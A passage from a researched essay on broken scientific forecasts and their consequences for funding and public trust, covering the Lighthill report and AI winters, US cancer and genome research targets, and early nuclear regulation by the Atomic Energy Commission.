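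Muehlhauser thinks that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce than to Simon and Minsky. If he is right, the optimists were overclaiming at the time, not just unlucky. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. He also calls his study unsystematic, and 46 of the 65 forecasts in it came from three small groups of people. He did not collect funding figures, so the study cannot show whether the forecasts caused the cuts.

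### Lighthill's report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as character recognition and machine translation. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which Lighthill called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two and included general problem solving, chess programs and table-top worlds of toy blocks. He found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and so little in B that he doubted AI was a single field.

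His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has *n* choices at each step and must look *r* steps ahead faces *n* to the power *r* possible sequences. With 30 choices, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position, looking four moves ahead means 810,000 sequences and looking ten ahead means about 590 trillion, so faster computers add very little depth. Programs did well only when programmers gave them a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, which undermined the hope of a general method.

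Lighthill made no costed recommendations and did not tell the Council to stop funding AI. He expected that over the next 25 years advanced automation would merge with the industries it served, and computer-based research on the central nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology, while robot building would lose prestige and then money. The published version left out all his comments on particular British groups, which were presumably what the Council most needed.

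Lighthill did use the field's broken forecasts as evidence. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the results of earlier ones. His skepticism proved right, since no machine came close by 2000. But he also refused to consider anything beyond the end of the century, because he thought it too uncertain to affect decisions in 1972.

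The Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an editors' introduction to the republished report. The government used the report to end support at all but two universities, according to a history quoted by Muehlhauser. British funding returned in the early 1980s with the Alvey programme, a national computing effort.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. If so, the Council already favoured the cut, and the broken forecasts mattered mainly as an argument for it.

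### The replies to Lighthill

The Council published several replies alongside the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour. He thought the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved, since a handful of scientists could not have matched a million years of human evolution in 25 years. But he also judged much British work to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away. He wanted to send young researchers to MIT and to have a machine that could run American software.

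Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill, but he objected to people treating machine translation as intellectually worthless just because it had failed as technology. He thought AI was too varied a field to have a policy about. The theoretical psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins welcomed the demand that projects be justified, and thought AI's main value lay in exact, testable theories of the mind. Michie complained that category B was a catch-all for any experimental programming without an obvious use.

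McCarthy, at Stanford, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". Lighthill's categories left out what McCarthy saw as AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving in their own right. Researchers had also known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and much of their work went into finding ways around it. But McCarthy conceded the point about forecasts. Some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had believed in them so strongly that they published mistaken dates for what computers would achieve. He asked his colleagues to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

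### Was there an American winter in the 1970s?

Congress's restrictions on military research spending explain what happened to American funding better than the usual story, in which Lighthill's doubts spread to Washington. Haigh finds that link unclear. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had funded the leading AI laboratories generously, without formal competition or promised results. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment, which became law in 1969, restricted the Defense Department to research with a military purpose, and by Haigh's account Congress applied an explicit ban of this kind to ARPA in 1973. These restrictions applied regardless of how accurate a laboratory's forecasts had been.

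Haigh doubts that there was a general American slump. Between 1973 and mid-1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its worst, membership of the main AI special interest group in the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241, already about double the 1969 figure, to 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suggests that whatever cuts there were fell on the elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so some laboratories may well have had a hard decade. Nevertheless, the historian Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, dates AI's "boomtimes" from about 1975, arguing that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

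### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The next promises, about expert systems, were narrower and more commercial. These programs apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, for example to diagnose blood infections. The best-known one, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, started with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into working computer configurations. The company said this system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988.

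In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who pioneered expert systems and co-founded three companies, campaigned for massive public spending to keep Japan from overtaking the United States. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military applications, including self-driving vehicles. Its planners assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

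The AI boom continued even though senior researchers saw the danger. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" that expectations were too high. In his worst case, autonomous vehicles failed, the Japanese government gave up on computing, the start-ups folded and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some were already calling this the AI winter.

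The AI boom of the 1980s ended without a verdict from a committee like ALPAC. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, describes how customers found that a system meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few companies could afford. DARPA dropped its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and quietly moved its computing money towards high-performance machines. Some of its speech recognition work had gone well, and Reagan-era budget cuts contributed to the retreat. Japan's project ran for roughly its planned ten years and ended in 1992 without producing intelligent computers.

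Of the three cases, this one best fits the theory that hype causes winters, because buyers had paid for a specific benefit and could see they were not getting it. But hype alone cannot explain it, because relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also started as a bold idea that many thought impractical, and start-ups with university connections sold them in the same years. They worked at a cost customers could afford, and Oracle grew rich selling them.

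### New names for the work

McDermott's worst case ended with everybody hurriedly renaming their projects, and something like that happened. Haigh finds that by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. Over those decades, researchers who trained networks of simulated neurons mostly called their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

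It's harder to show that researchers avoided the term "AI" because of its bad reputation. Haigh's explanation is that AI researchers had defined their field around symbols and rules, which excluded neural-network researchers. During the boom, companies had already promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial label than AI. Stöckle suggests that modest names such as "speech recognition" helped the field recover by promising less, but offers no direct evidence. The most direct testimony is a 2005 *New York Times* article, which reported that some computer scientists had avoided the term "AI" for fear that people would take them for wild-eyed dreamers. Concern about reputation was therefore one motive among several, and nobody seems to have measured how common it was.

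The field's standing with other computer scientists also fell. AI researchers won four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, and none between 1995 and 2010.

### Were the early warnings discounted?

AI's pioneers gave warnings as well as promises. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine could pursue the wrong goal faster than its operators could stop it. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in the same journal that machines have no will and only carry out what people intend. He based his objection on the nature of machines, not on anyone's forecasting record. In 1963 Shannon said that a machine takeover was a long way off, if it ever happened, because existing machines were so limited and general problems so hard to program.

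Good's case is more complicated because he attached a forecast to his warning. In 1965 he described an ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1970 he had moved his expected date for such a machine from 1978 to 1994, give or take ten years. The change gave anyone following his work a reason to doubt his dates, but few people outside the field seem to have been paying attention.

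Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in a 1976 book that computers should never make certain decisions, even if they could. McCarthy dismissed the book as moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum had no forecast to defend and criticized his colleagues' grand claims, so their failures should have helped his case.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which an audience rejected an early warning about AI because the promised benefits had failed to arrive. The closest example is Lighthill, who discounted his correspondents' talk of superhuman machines because of the field's record, but they had described such machines as awe-inspiring rather than dangerous. The failures may instead have affected the researchers themselves. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the collection he used contains only three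 individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992. Older researchers had learned to avoid such claims and told younger ones to do the same. Researchers who no longer predicted such machines in public had little occasion to warn about them.

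## Cancer and genome research: missed promises and public trust

Cancer and genome researchers missed target dates as well known as any in fusion or early AI, but their funders kept paying, and Americans' confidence in scientists barely changed in the years when those dates passed.

### A cure by 1976

In December 1969 a lobbying group with ties to the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer and asking why the country should not try to do so by its 200th birthday, in 1976. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought a cure was very close and needed only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon program. In July 1970 the House of Representatives passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976.

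Other politicians were more careful. In March 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough introduced a resolution that made the conquest of cancer a national goal but called for a panel of consultants to examine the prospects for success, according to the Cancer History Project's page on the *Report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer*. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), Nixon warned that "instant breakthroughs are few" and asked for patience over an unknown length of time. When he signed the National Cancer Act that December, he gave no date for success but said Congress was "totally committed to provide the funds that are necessary, whatever is necessary", according to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that leads cancer research.

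The NCI's budget rose from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $815 million in fiscal 1977, more than doubling after inflation, but no general cure was in sight. In January 1975 the institute's director, Frank Rauscher, published a progress report that described the goal as developing and applying ways to reduce cancer illness and death, without setting a target year. *A document in perspective* (The Cancer Letter, 2021) reprints the report with comments by the oncologist Otis Brawley, who notes that officials often issued such reports to maintain momentum and public support.

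Rauscher's main evidence of progress concerned breast cancer. A screening program had found tumours in about 300 women without symptoms, and 75% of these women had no cancer in nearby lymph nodes, compared with the usual 45%. Brawley objects that early detection is not the same as preventing deaths, and that the program started before radiologists and pathologists had enough training. A pathologist later reviewed 506 of the program's smallest growths and judged that 66 were not cancer. Surgeons had already treated almost all of those 66 women, usually with a radical mastectomy. The hurry to show progress may have done more harm here than missing the target date.

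### Half as many deaths by 2000

In the mid-1980s the NCI adopted its own goal of halving the age-adjusted cancer death rate by 2000. Age adjustment means recalculating each year's rate as if the population always had the same mix of ages. Without it, an aging population could push the death rate up even if treatments were improving.

*Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) compared US cancer deaths in 1962 and 1982. They rose 56%, from 278,562 to 433,795. Most of the increase came from a larger and older population, but the age-adjusted rate also rose 8.7%, from 170 to 185 deaths per 100,000 people. Bailar and Smith concluded that the country was losing the war against cancer, and they wanted researchers to shift their emphasis from treatment to prevention.

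The NCI preferred to measure progress by the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, and its short-term goal was 50%. Bailar and Smith thought this share could rise without anyone living longer. Suppose 40 of 100 people with dangerous cancers survive for five years. If doctors screen more widely and record 20 harmless growths as cancers, the survival rate rises to 60 of 120, or 50%, but the same 60 people die. Something like this seems to have happened in 1974, when many women went for screening after the wives of the president and vice-president disclosed that they had breast cancer. Recorded cases jumped for a year, with no matching change in deaths.

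Some colleagues argued that Bailar and Smith should have left out lung cancer, since smoking had caused most of its increase and the death rate from all other cancers had fallen. Bailar and Smith replied that nobody had clearly explained why lung cancer should be excluded. The critics had a point about judging treatment research, which cannot stop people from smoking. But Bailar and Smith were right to count lung cancer when judging the NCI's forecast, because the NCI had promised to halve deaths from all cancers.

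The Cancer Letter reported the response under the headline *NCI Leaders, Others Defend Cancer Program Against Bailar's Charge* (1986). In *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), Bailar and Heather Gornik, a medical student, repeated the audit with data up to 1994 and called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing". They wrote that death rates were "barely declining", as the University of Chicago Chronicle (1997) reported, and that hopes of a large reduction by 2000 had been misplaced. Bailar later wrote in *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the rate had peaked in 1991 and then fallen by less than 1% a year through the 1990s. In 2000 it was about 6% below its mid-1980s level, whereas the NCI had aimed for a 50% reduction.

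Neither audit led to a visible funding cut. After the second, the patient advocate Ellen Stovall wrote a letter calling for more funding for all cancer research, according to The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment* (1997). The NCI's budget nearly doubled between fiscal 1997 and 2003, as part of a doubling of the budget of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fusion's overseers in Congress had likewise provided extra money in 1974 and 1976 when a reactor fell behind schedule.

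### An end to suffering and death by 2015

In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He thought people would still get cancer, but that doctors could prevent some cases, cure others and manage the rest as chronic illnesses. Even this was an overclaim, because the death rate had fallen by about 12% in the previous 12 years and he expected it to fall almost to zero in the next 12.

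The table lists the NCI's budget and the cancer death rate beside each forecast. Budgets are for fiscal years and are not adjusted for inflation. Death rates are per 100,000 people, adjusted to the age mix of the US population in 2000, so they are higher than those in the 1986 audit, which used the 1980 age mix.

| Forecast | Budget when made | Death rate when made | Budget at the deadline | Death rate at the deadline |
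|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–71: a cure by 1976 | $233 million | 199 | $762 million | 202 |
| Mid-1980s: half the death rate by 2000 | $1.2 billion | 211 | $3.3 billion | 199 |
| 2003: no suffering or death by 2015 | $4.6 billion | 190 | $5.0 billion | 159 |
| 2022: half the death rate within 25 years | $6.9 billion | 142 | Due 2047 | Due 2047 |

In 2022, President Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot with the NCI's old goal of halving the cancer death rate, but allowed 25 years instead of about 15. The rate would have to fall by about 2.7% a year, roughly twice its average pace since 1991.

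Budget figures that aren't adjusted for inflation exaggerate how steadily support grew. Between fiscal 1977 and 1986, the NCI's budget lost about a seventh of its value to inflation while the rest of the NIH grew, so the NCI's share of the total fell from about a third to about a quarter. This decline is the closest thing to a penalty for missing the 1976 target in the history of cancer funding. But Congress had just more than doubled the NCI's inflation-adjusted budget and may have thought that was enough. The budget also lost about a sixth of its value between 2003 and 2015, but the whole NIH was shrinking almost as fast. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting the NCI by more than a third as part of a deep cut to the whole NIH. Congress refused and gave the institute slightly more than the $7.2 billion it had in 2024.

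By 2023 the cancer death rate was about 142 per 100,000 people, a third below its 1991 peak. The American Cancer Society estimates that the decline has prevented 4.8 million deaths, and credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. In the 2010s a sceptic could still make a strong case against the program. Scientific American's *Sorry, But So Far War on Cancer Has Been a Bust* repeated a journalist's calculation that the cancer death rate had fallen by only 5% since 1950, compared with 64% for heart disease. The cancer rate is now about a quarter below its 1950 level. All three forecasts whose target dates have passed were badly wrong, but a taxpayer looking back from 2026 could reasonably think the money was well spent.

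### The genome: finished early, useful late

Genome researchers met their forecast for sequencing human DNA, but not their forecasts of the benefits that would follow. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to finish the sequence within 15 years for about $3 billion. Scientists declared it complete in April 2003, two years early and under budget, although some difficult stretches were not finished until 2022.

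The medical forecasts did much worse. In 1989 Daniel Koshland defended the Human Genome Project in *Science*, which he edited, as a route to preventing mental illness. He compared leaving mentally ill people neglected or homeless to buying iron lungs for polio patients instead of working on a vaccine. In a 1999 lecture Francis Collins, who led the project, imagined a young man in 2010 who learns his risks of common diseases from genetic tests and takes steps to avoid them. At the White House in June 2000, President Clinton said the genome would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Collins then predicted a complete transformation of treatment in 15 to 20 years.

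These forecasts depended partly on many geneticists' hope that a modest number of common DNA variants would explain much of the risk of illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes. Researchers instead found hundreds of variants for each disease, and most had tiny effects. If a variant raises someone's risk of a disease from 10% to 11%, knowing about it hardly changes what a doctor should advise.

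In 2010, ten years after the White House announcement, journalists and scientists assessed what the project had achieved. That February, Nina Paynter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on a study that followed about 19,000 American women for 12 years. A score combining 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of heart disease based on the standard risk factors, but asking about family history did. Collins wrote in *Nature* that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. He argued that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. Craig Venter, who had led the rival private sequencing effort, told *Der Spiegel* that the medical benefits so far were close to zero.

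The bad reviews had little effect on funding. The budget of the NIH's genome institute was about $340 million in fiscal 2000, $520 million in 2010 and $660 million in 2023. After inflation, it grew in the first decade and slipped slightly afterwards. In January 2015 President Obama proposed $215 million for a Precision Medicine Initiative, whose largest part was a plan to collect genetic and health data from a million Americans.

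Michael Joyner, Nigel Paneth and John Ioannidis criticized this pattern in a 2016 *JAMA* article, *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* They argued that one idea had dominated American medical research for decades: that deeper knowledge of genes and cells, together with better information technology, would transform health. The benefits had been small compared with the promises, but supporters treated each disappointment as a reason for more data and money. By a rough keyword count, more than half of the NIH's outside grants mentioned genes, genomes, stem cells or regenerative medicine. They wanted funders to judge such ideas by measurable gains in health and to move money away from those that fell short.

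The keyword count overstates the problem, because almost any modern biologist might mention genes in a grant application without promising a medical revolution. The argument about incentives is stronger. Once universities, companies and careers depend on a program, few of the people who know it best have any reason to say it has failed. Continued funding is then poor evidence that the program kept its credibility, because its support may come only from people who benefit from it.

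Genomics has produced more benefits since then. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. Oncologists routinely sequence tumours to choose drugs, and pregnant women can have a blood test for Down's syndrome instead of going straight to a riskier procedure. In 2023 US regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease. Eric Minikel and colleagues calculated in 2024 that drug programs with supporting genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

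Scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, and a drug combination that helps about 90% of patients reached the market 30 years later, in 2019. Cystic fibrosis is caused by a single faulty gene, while Collins's forecast of 15 to 20 years covered medicine as a whole, including illnesses that involve hundreds of genes.

### Stem cells and California's voters

In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71 with 59% of the vote, letting the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. The federal government then funded embryonic stem-cell research only on a limited set of cell lines. Patients and celebrities who campaigned for the measure talked of cures for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and paralysis, and the campaign's economists forecast billions of dollars in savings and revenue for the state.

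Most of the promised cures did not come. Trinh and Turner (2025) note in *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* that few stem-cell therapies have reached routine use. When the money was running out in 2020, the campaigners asked for $5.5 billion more, and 51% of voters agreed, down from 59% for the first request. The fall may reflect some disappointment, although the second request was much larger and came during a pandemic and a recession. In 2025 researchers reported that 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving a full dose of cells grown from stem cells, so at least one promised benefit may be coming.

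Trinh and Turner also describe a harm that comes from too much trust in promises rather than from lost trust. Exaggerated claims about stem cells make it easier for businesses to sell patients unproven treatments, sometimes fraudulently.

### What Americans told interviewers

The best long-run evidence on public trust is the General Social Survey, which researchers at the University of Chicago have run since 1972. Interviewers name a list of institutions, including "the scientific community", and ask whether the respondent has a great deal of confidence, only some confidence or hardly any confidence in "the people running these institutions". The AP-NORC Center's *Amidst the Pandemic, Confidence in the Scientific Community Becomes Increasingly Polarized* (2022) prints the full wording. Analysts usually report the share who answer "a great deal".

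The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the leaders of the scientific community was 37% in 1973 and 44% in 2018, the last survey before the pandemic. Between those years it stayed between 35% and 45%, according to the National Science Board's *Public confidence in institutional leaders, by type of institution* (2020). Average confidence in the other institutions surveyed in both years fell from about 30% to 22%. Pew Research Center's *Public confidence in scientists has remained stable for decades* counts science among the most stable of about a dozen institutions. Confidence in science fell after 2020, but *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that most other institutions lost about as much or more.

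If broken forecasts damaged trust, confidence might have dropped just after a well-known forecast's date passed or a critical review appeared. The table gives National Science Board figures from the surveys before and after five such events, showing the share of respondents who had a great deal of confidence.

| Event | Science before | Science after | Medicine before | Medicine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
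| The 1976 date for a cancer cure passes | 42% (1976) | 41% (1977) | 54% | 53% |
| Bailar and Smith's audit, 1986 | 39% (1986) | 41% (1987) | 47% | 51% |
| Bailar's second audit, 1997 | 40% (1996) | 40% (1998) | 45% | 45% |
| Ten-year genome reviews, 2010 | 38% (2008) | 41% (2012) | 40% | 40% |
| The 2015 date for ending cancer deaths passes | 41% (2014) | 40% (2016) | 37% | 36% |

Most surveys had one or two thousand respondents, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance. The largest change, in medicine after the 1986 audit, was in the opposite direction from what the theory that missed promises reduce trust would predict. Confidence in science dropped to 36% in 1978, but confidence in all twelve other institutions, including the military and the banks, also fell that year.

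Any damage from cancer promises is more likely to appear in confidence in medicine, which fell from 54% in 1973 to 37% in 2018, a larger fall than the average. The largest fall between two surveys, from 61% in 1974 to 51% in 1975, came before the 1976 target date for a cure. Another, from 48% to 40% between 1991 and 1993, came when no famous cancer forecast was due and politicians were arguing about the cost of health insurance. People asked about those who run medicine probably think of hospitals, insurers and bills before they think of a research institute's targets.

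The question has limits. Commercial pollsters wrote it in the 1960s to cover many institutions at once, and it was never meant to measure trust in science, according to a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's site. Trust can also change within groups while the total stays stable. Gauchat, in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, found that trust held steady from 1974 to 2010 in most groups but fell among conservatives. Cancer and genome forecasts reached people of every political opinion, so they are an unlikely cause of a decline in only one group. Differences by education also count against the theory that broken forecasts reduced trust. Graduates presumably read more science news and so hear of more broken forecasts, yet in 2018, 59% of people with a bachelor's degree had a great deal of confidence in scientists, against 37% of those who had finished only high school, according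 to the National Science Board's *Public confidence in leaders of the scientific and medical communities* (2020).

Willingness to fund research measures public support more directly than confidence does. In 2018, 45% of Americans thought the government spent too little on scientific research, and the AP-NORC Center reports the same figure for 2021.

### Does hype lower trust?

Many scholars say that unmet promises erode public trust in science, but Master and Resnik found little evidence for the claim and called for studies that could test it. *Below the Surface* still cites them in support of it. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees investigations of research misconduct, also cites them for "a real risk of further erosion" of public trust when promises fall short.

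*Exaggerated claims risk ruining public trust in medical research* (Research Professional News, 2017) reported that experts writing for Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences partly blamed exaggeration by university press offices for falling trust. In their survey of 2,000 people, 37% trusted evidence from medical research, while 65% trusted medical advice from friends and family. A single survey cannot show that trust fell, let alone why. In *The Price Of Hype*, Campbell (2015) wrote that the public was right to feel jaded about stem cells, but offered no data on whether it did. Trinh and Turner acknowledge that some researchers see little evidence that hype causes distrust, but say they still share the concern that it does.

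A few experiments come closer to a test. In 2008 Jakob Jensen gave 601 people news stories about cancer research and varied whether the stories mentioned the studies' limitations. Readers trusted the scientists more when the stories mentioned limitations, particularly when the scientists themselves had raised them. *The hype effect*, a 2025 preprint, describes an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten videos about AI in finance or self-driving cars. The videos differed in how much they exaggerated and whether the predicted outcome was good or bad, but neither difference had much direct effect on how credible viewers found the scientists. Viewers who felt more anxious gave lower ratings to everyone.

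These studies measure how people react when they first hear an exaggerated or careful statement. None of the participants waited for a promised benefit that never came, which is the experience that supposedly destroys trust. Nobody seems to have tested how people judge a new claim from scientists whose earlier forecast they heard and later learned had failed. For now, the best-supported view is that hype about cancer and genomes had no large effect on trust in science as a whole. Its effect on trust in particular institutes or researchers is unknown.

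### Why support survived

Partial benefits explain public opinion better in the later decades than in the earlier ones, because the cancer death rate rose for 20 years after the 1971 Act. During those years voters could still see particular successes, such as children who survived leukaemia and young men who survived testicular cancer. Bailar and Smith acknowledged that deaths had fallen notably among people under 30, who accounted for only 1 or 2% of cancer deaths. These survivors were too few to change the overall death rate much, but they may have had a far larger effect on public opinion.

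The goal itself probably mattered more. Machine translation lost its funding after a committee found that its customers could manage without it, whereas almost every member of Congress knows someone who has died of cancer. When a program misses a goal that people badly want, they can conclude that it needs more money, as Stovall did in 1997. The cancer program also had supporters in many states, because the 1971 Act had created a national network of cancer centres. Leaders of AI companies now make forecasts about the same disease.

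The public may also never have noticed that the forecasts failed. In Undark's *Why Do So Many Astronomy Discoveries Fail*, the journalist Charles Seife recalls that the 1996 claim of fossils in a Martian meteorite drew headlines and a speech by President Clinton, then "quietly faded away". A forecast for 2015 gets even less follow-up because no event marks its failure.

*Trusting but forgetting impressive science* (Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier, 2025) offers a related explanation. British participants read short texts about archaeology or insects, some plain and some full of surprising findings. After the surprising texts, they rated the scientists as more competent (3.76 against 3.26 on a five-point scale) and trusted the field more. In a second experiment, the good impression remained even though participants had forgotten much of what they had just read. If trust works like this, schools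 and documentaries build a general respect for science that one missed deadline would barely affect. But the same process could also preserve a bad impression. *Below the Surface* suggests that it does, and that people stay disappointed after forgetting the promises themselves. Surveys show little sign of this before 2020.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for some of these forecasts. Lobbyists and the House of Representatives, not the NCI, set the 1976 date, and von Eschenbach had left the NCI to run the Food and Drug Administration long before 2015. Collins, by contrast, made the genome forecasts under his own name. The Senate confirmed him as director of the NIH in 2009, just before the disappointing reviews, and he held the post until 2021 under three presidents. The officials who chose him may have cared more about his finishing the sequence two years early than about when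 the cures would arrive.

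## Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle: promoting a technology while judging its safety

Americans relied on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to say whether nearby nuclear power stations were safe, but the AEC was also trying to get power stations built. The National Cancer Institute missed its target dates but did not have this conflict. NASA had a similar conflict with the Space Shuttle, because the managers who had promised cheap and frequent flights also decided whether each flight was safe to launch.

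The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of the country's atomic weapons in 1947, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also made it responsible for persuading private companies to develop nuclear power and for protecting the public from the hazards. Forecasters saw no immediate need for the electricity, and Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, attributes the rush to develop nuclear power to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop it first, and they wanted to show that atomic energy could be used for good.

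### Strauss's forecast

In September 1954 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also forecast much longer lives and an end to great famines. He did not say what would generate the electricity, and the nuclear industry has argued since at least 1980 that he meant fusion. This seems plausible at first, because the AEC's fusion research was still secret and Strauss championed it.

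Strauss almost certainly meant fission. Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the idea that he meant fusion. Strauss's staff had suggested material about reactors, and the speech discussed the economics of fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He stood by the phrase, compared electricity to unmetered water, and said the day might be "close at hand". But when he made the fusion program public in August 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

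Power companies rejected the forecast at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still pay for the plant, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the forecast a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their prices. James Ramey, later an AEC commissioner, thought nobody had taken it very seriously.

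Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body ought not to make predictions. He also knew that nuclear plants would lose money for years. Prospective reactor buyers therefore discounted the forecast from the start, although newspaper readers may not have. The AEC kept making similar promises. In 1971 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote in a book for the public that nuclear power would "soon" be cheap and abundant enough to speed the development of poor countries.

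### A ground-breaking before the permit

The AEC's two jobs came into conflict within two years. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside reactor experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there safely. While the staff were still reviewing the application, Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking.

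The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the members kept it confidential. The commissioners then approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the company resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. Congress responded by requiring the AEC to publish such reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the agency but advised against it because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator.

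### Moving money to the breeder

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel. Engineers had counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity. But in the 1960s utilities began ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though nobody had run one much above 200. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core could break through the containment. From then on, safety depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which had to flood the core with water before the fuel melted.

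Nobody had tested such a system in a working reactor. The AEC planned to do so in Idaho by deliberately breaking a pipe in a small reactor called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests). The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, at first expected to begin the tests in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, writes that they were delayed because Phillips managed the work badly, the AEC changed the purpose of the tests partway through, and it demanded strict quality standards for a reactor that it was going to put through an accident.

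The AEC's favourite project was the fast breeder, a reactor that turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it burns. The agency told budget officials that breeders would supply virtually unlimited low-cost energy, and Seaborg called them "a priority national goal". Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, oversaw both the breeder and safety research. When the Johnson and Nixon administrations held down his budget, he cut safety research on light-water reactors, the type utilities were building, and increased it for breeders. Annual spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million in 1968–71. Breeder safety received $7 million in fiscal 1970.

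The budget office asked the AEC why safety research should keep growing when the agency was licensing reactors it had judged to be safe. The AEC answered that it had mostly granted permits to build, not to operate, and that many safety questions were still open. Budget officials were in effect using the AEC's safety judgments as a reason not to pay for testing those judgments. Reactor manufacturers also wanted less of this research, because they thought the AEC was studying accidents that would almost never happen.

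### The cooling tests of 1970

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers ran four small experiments to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

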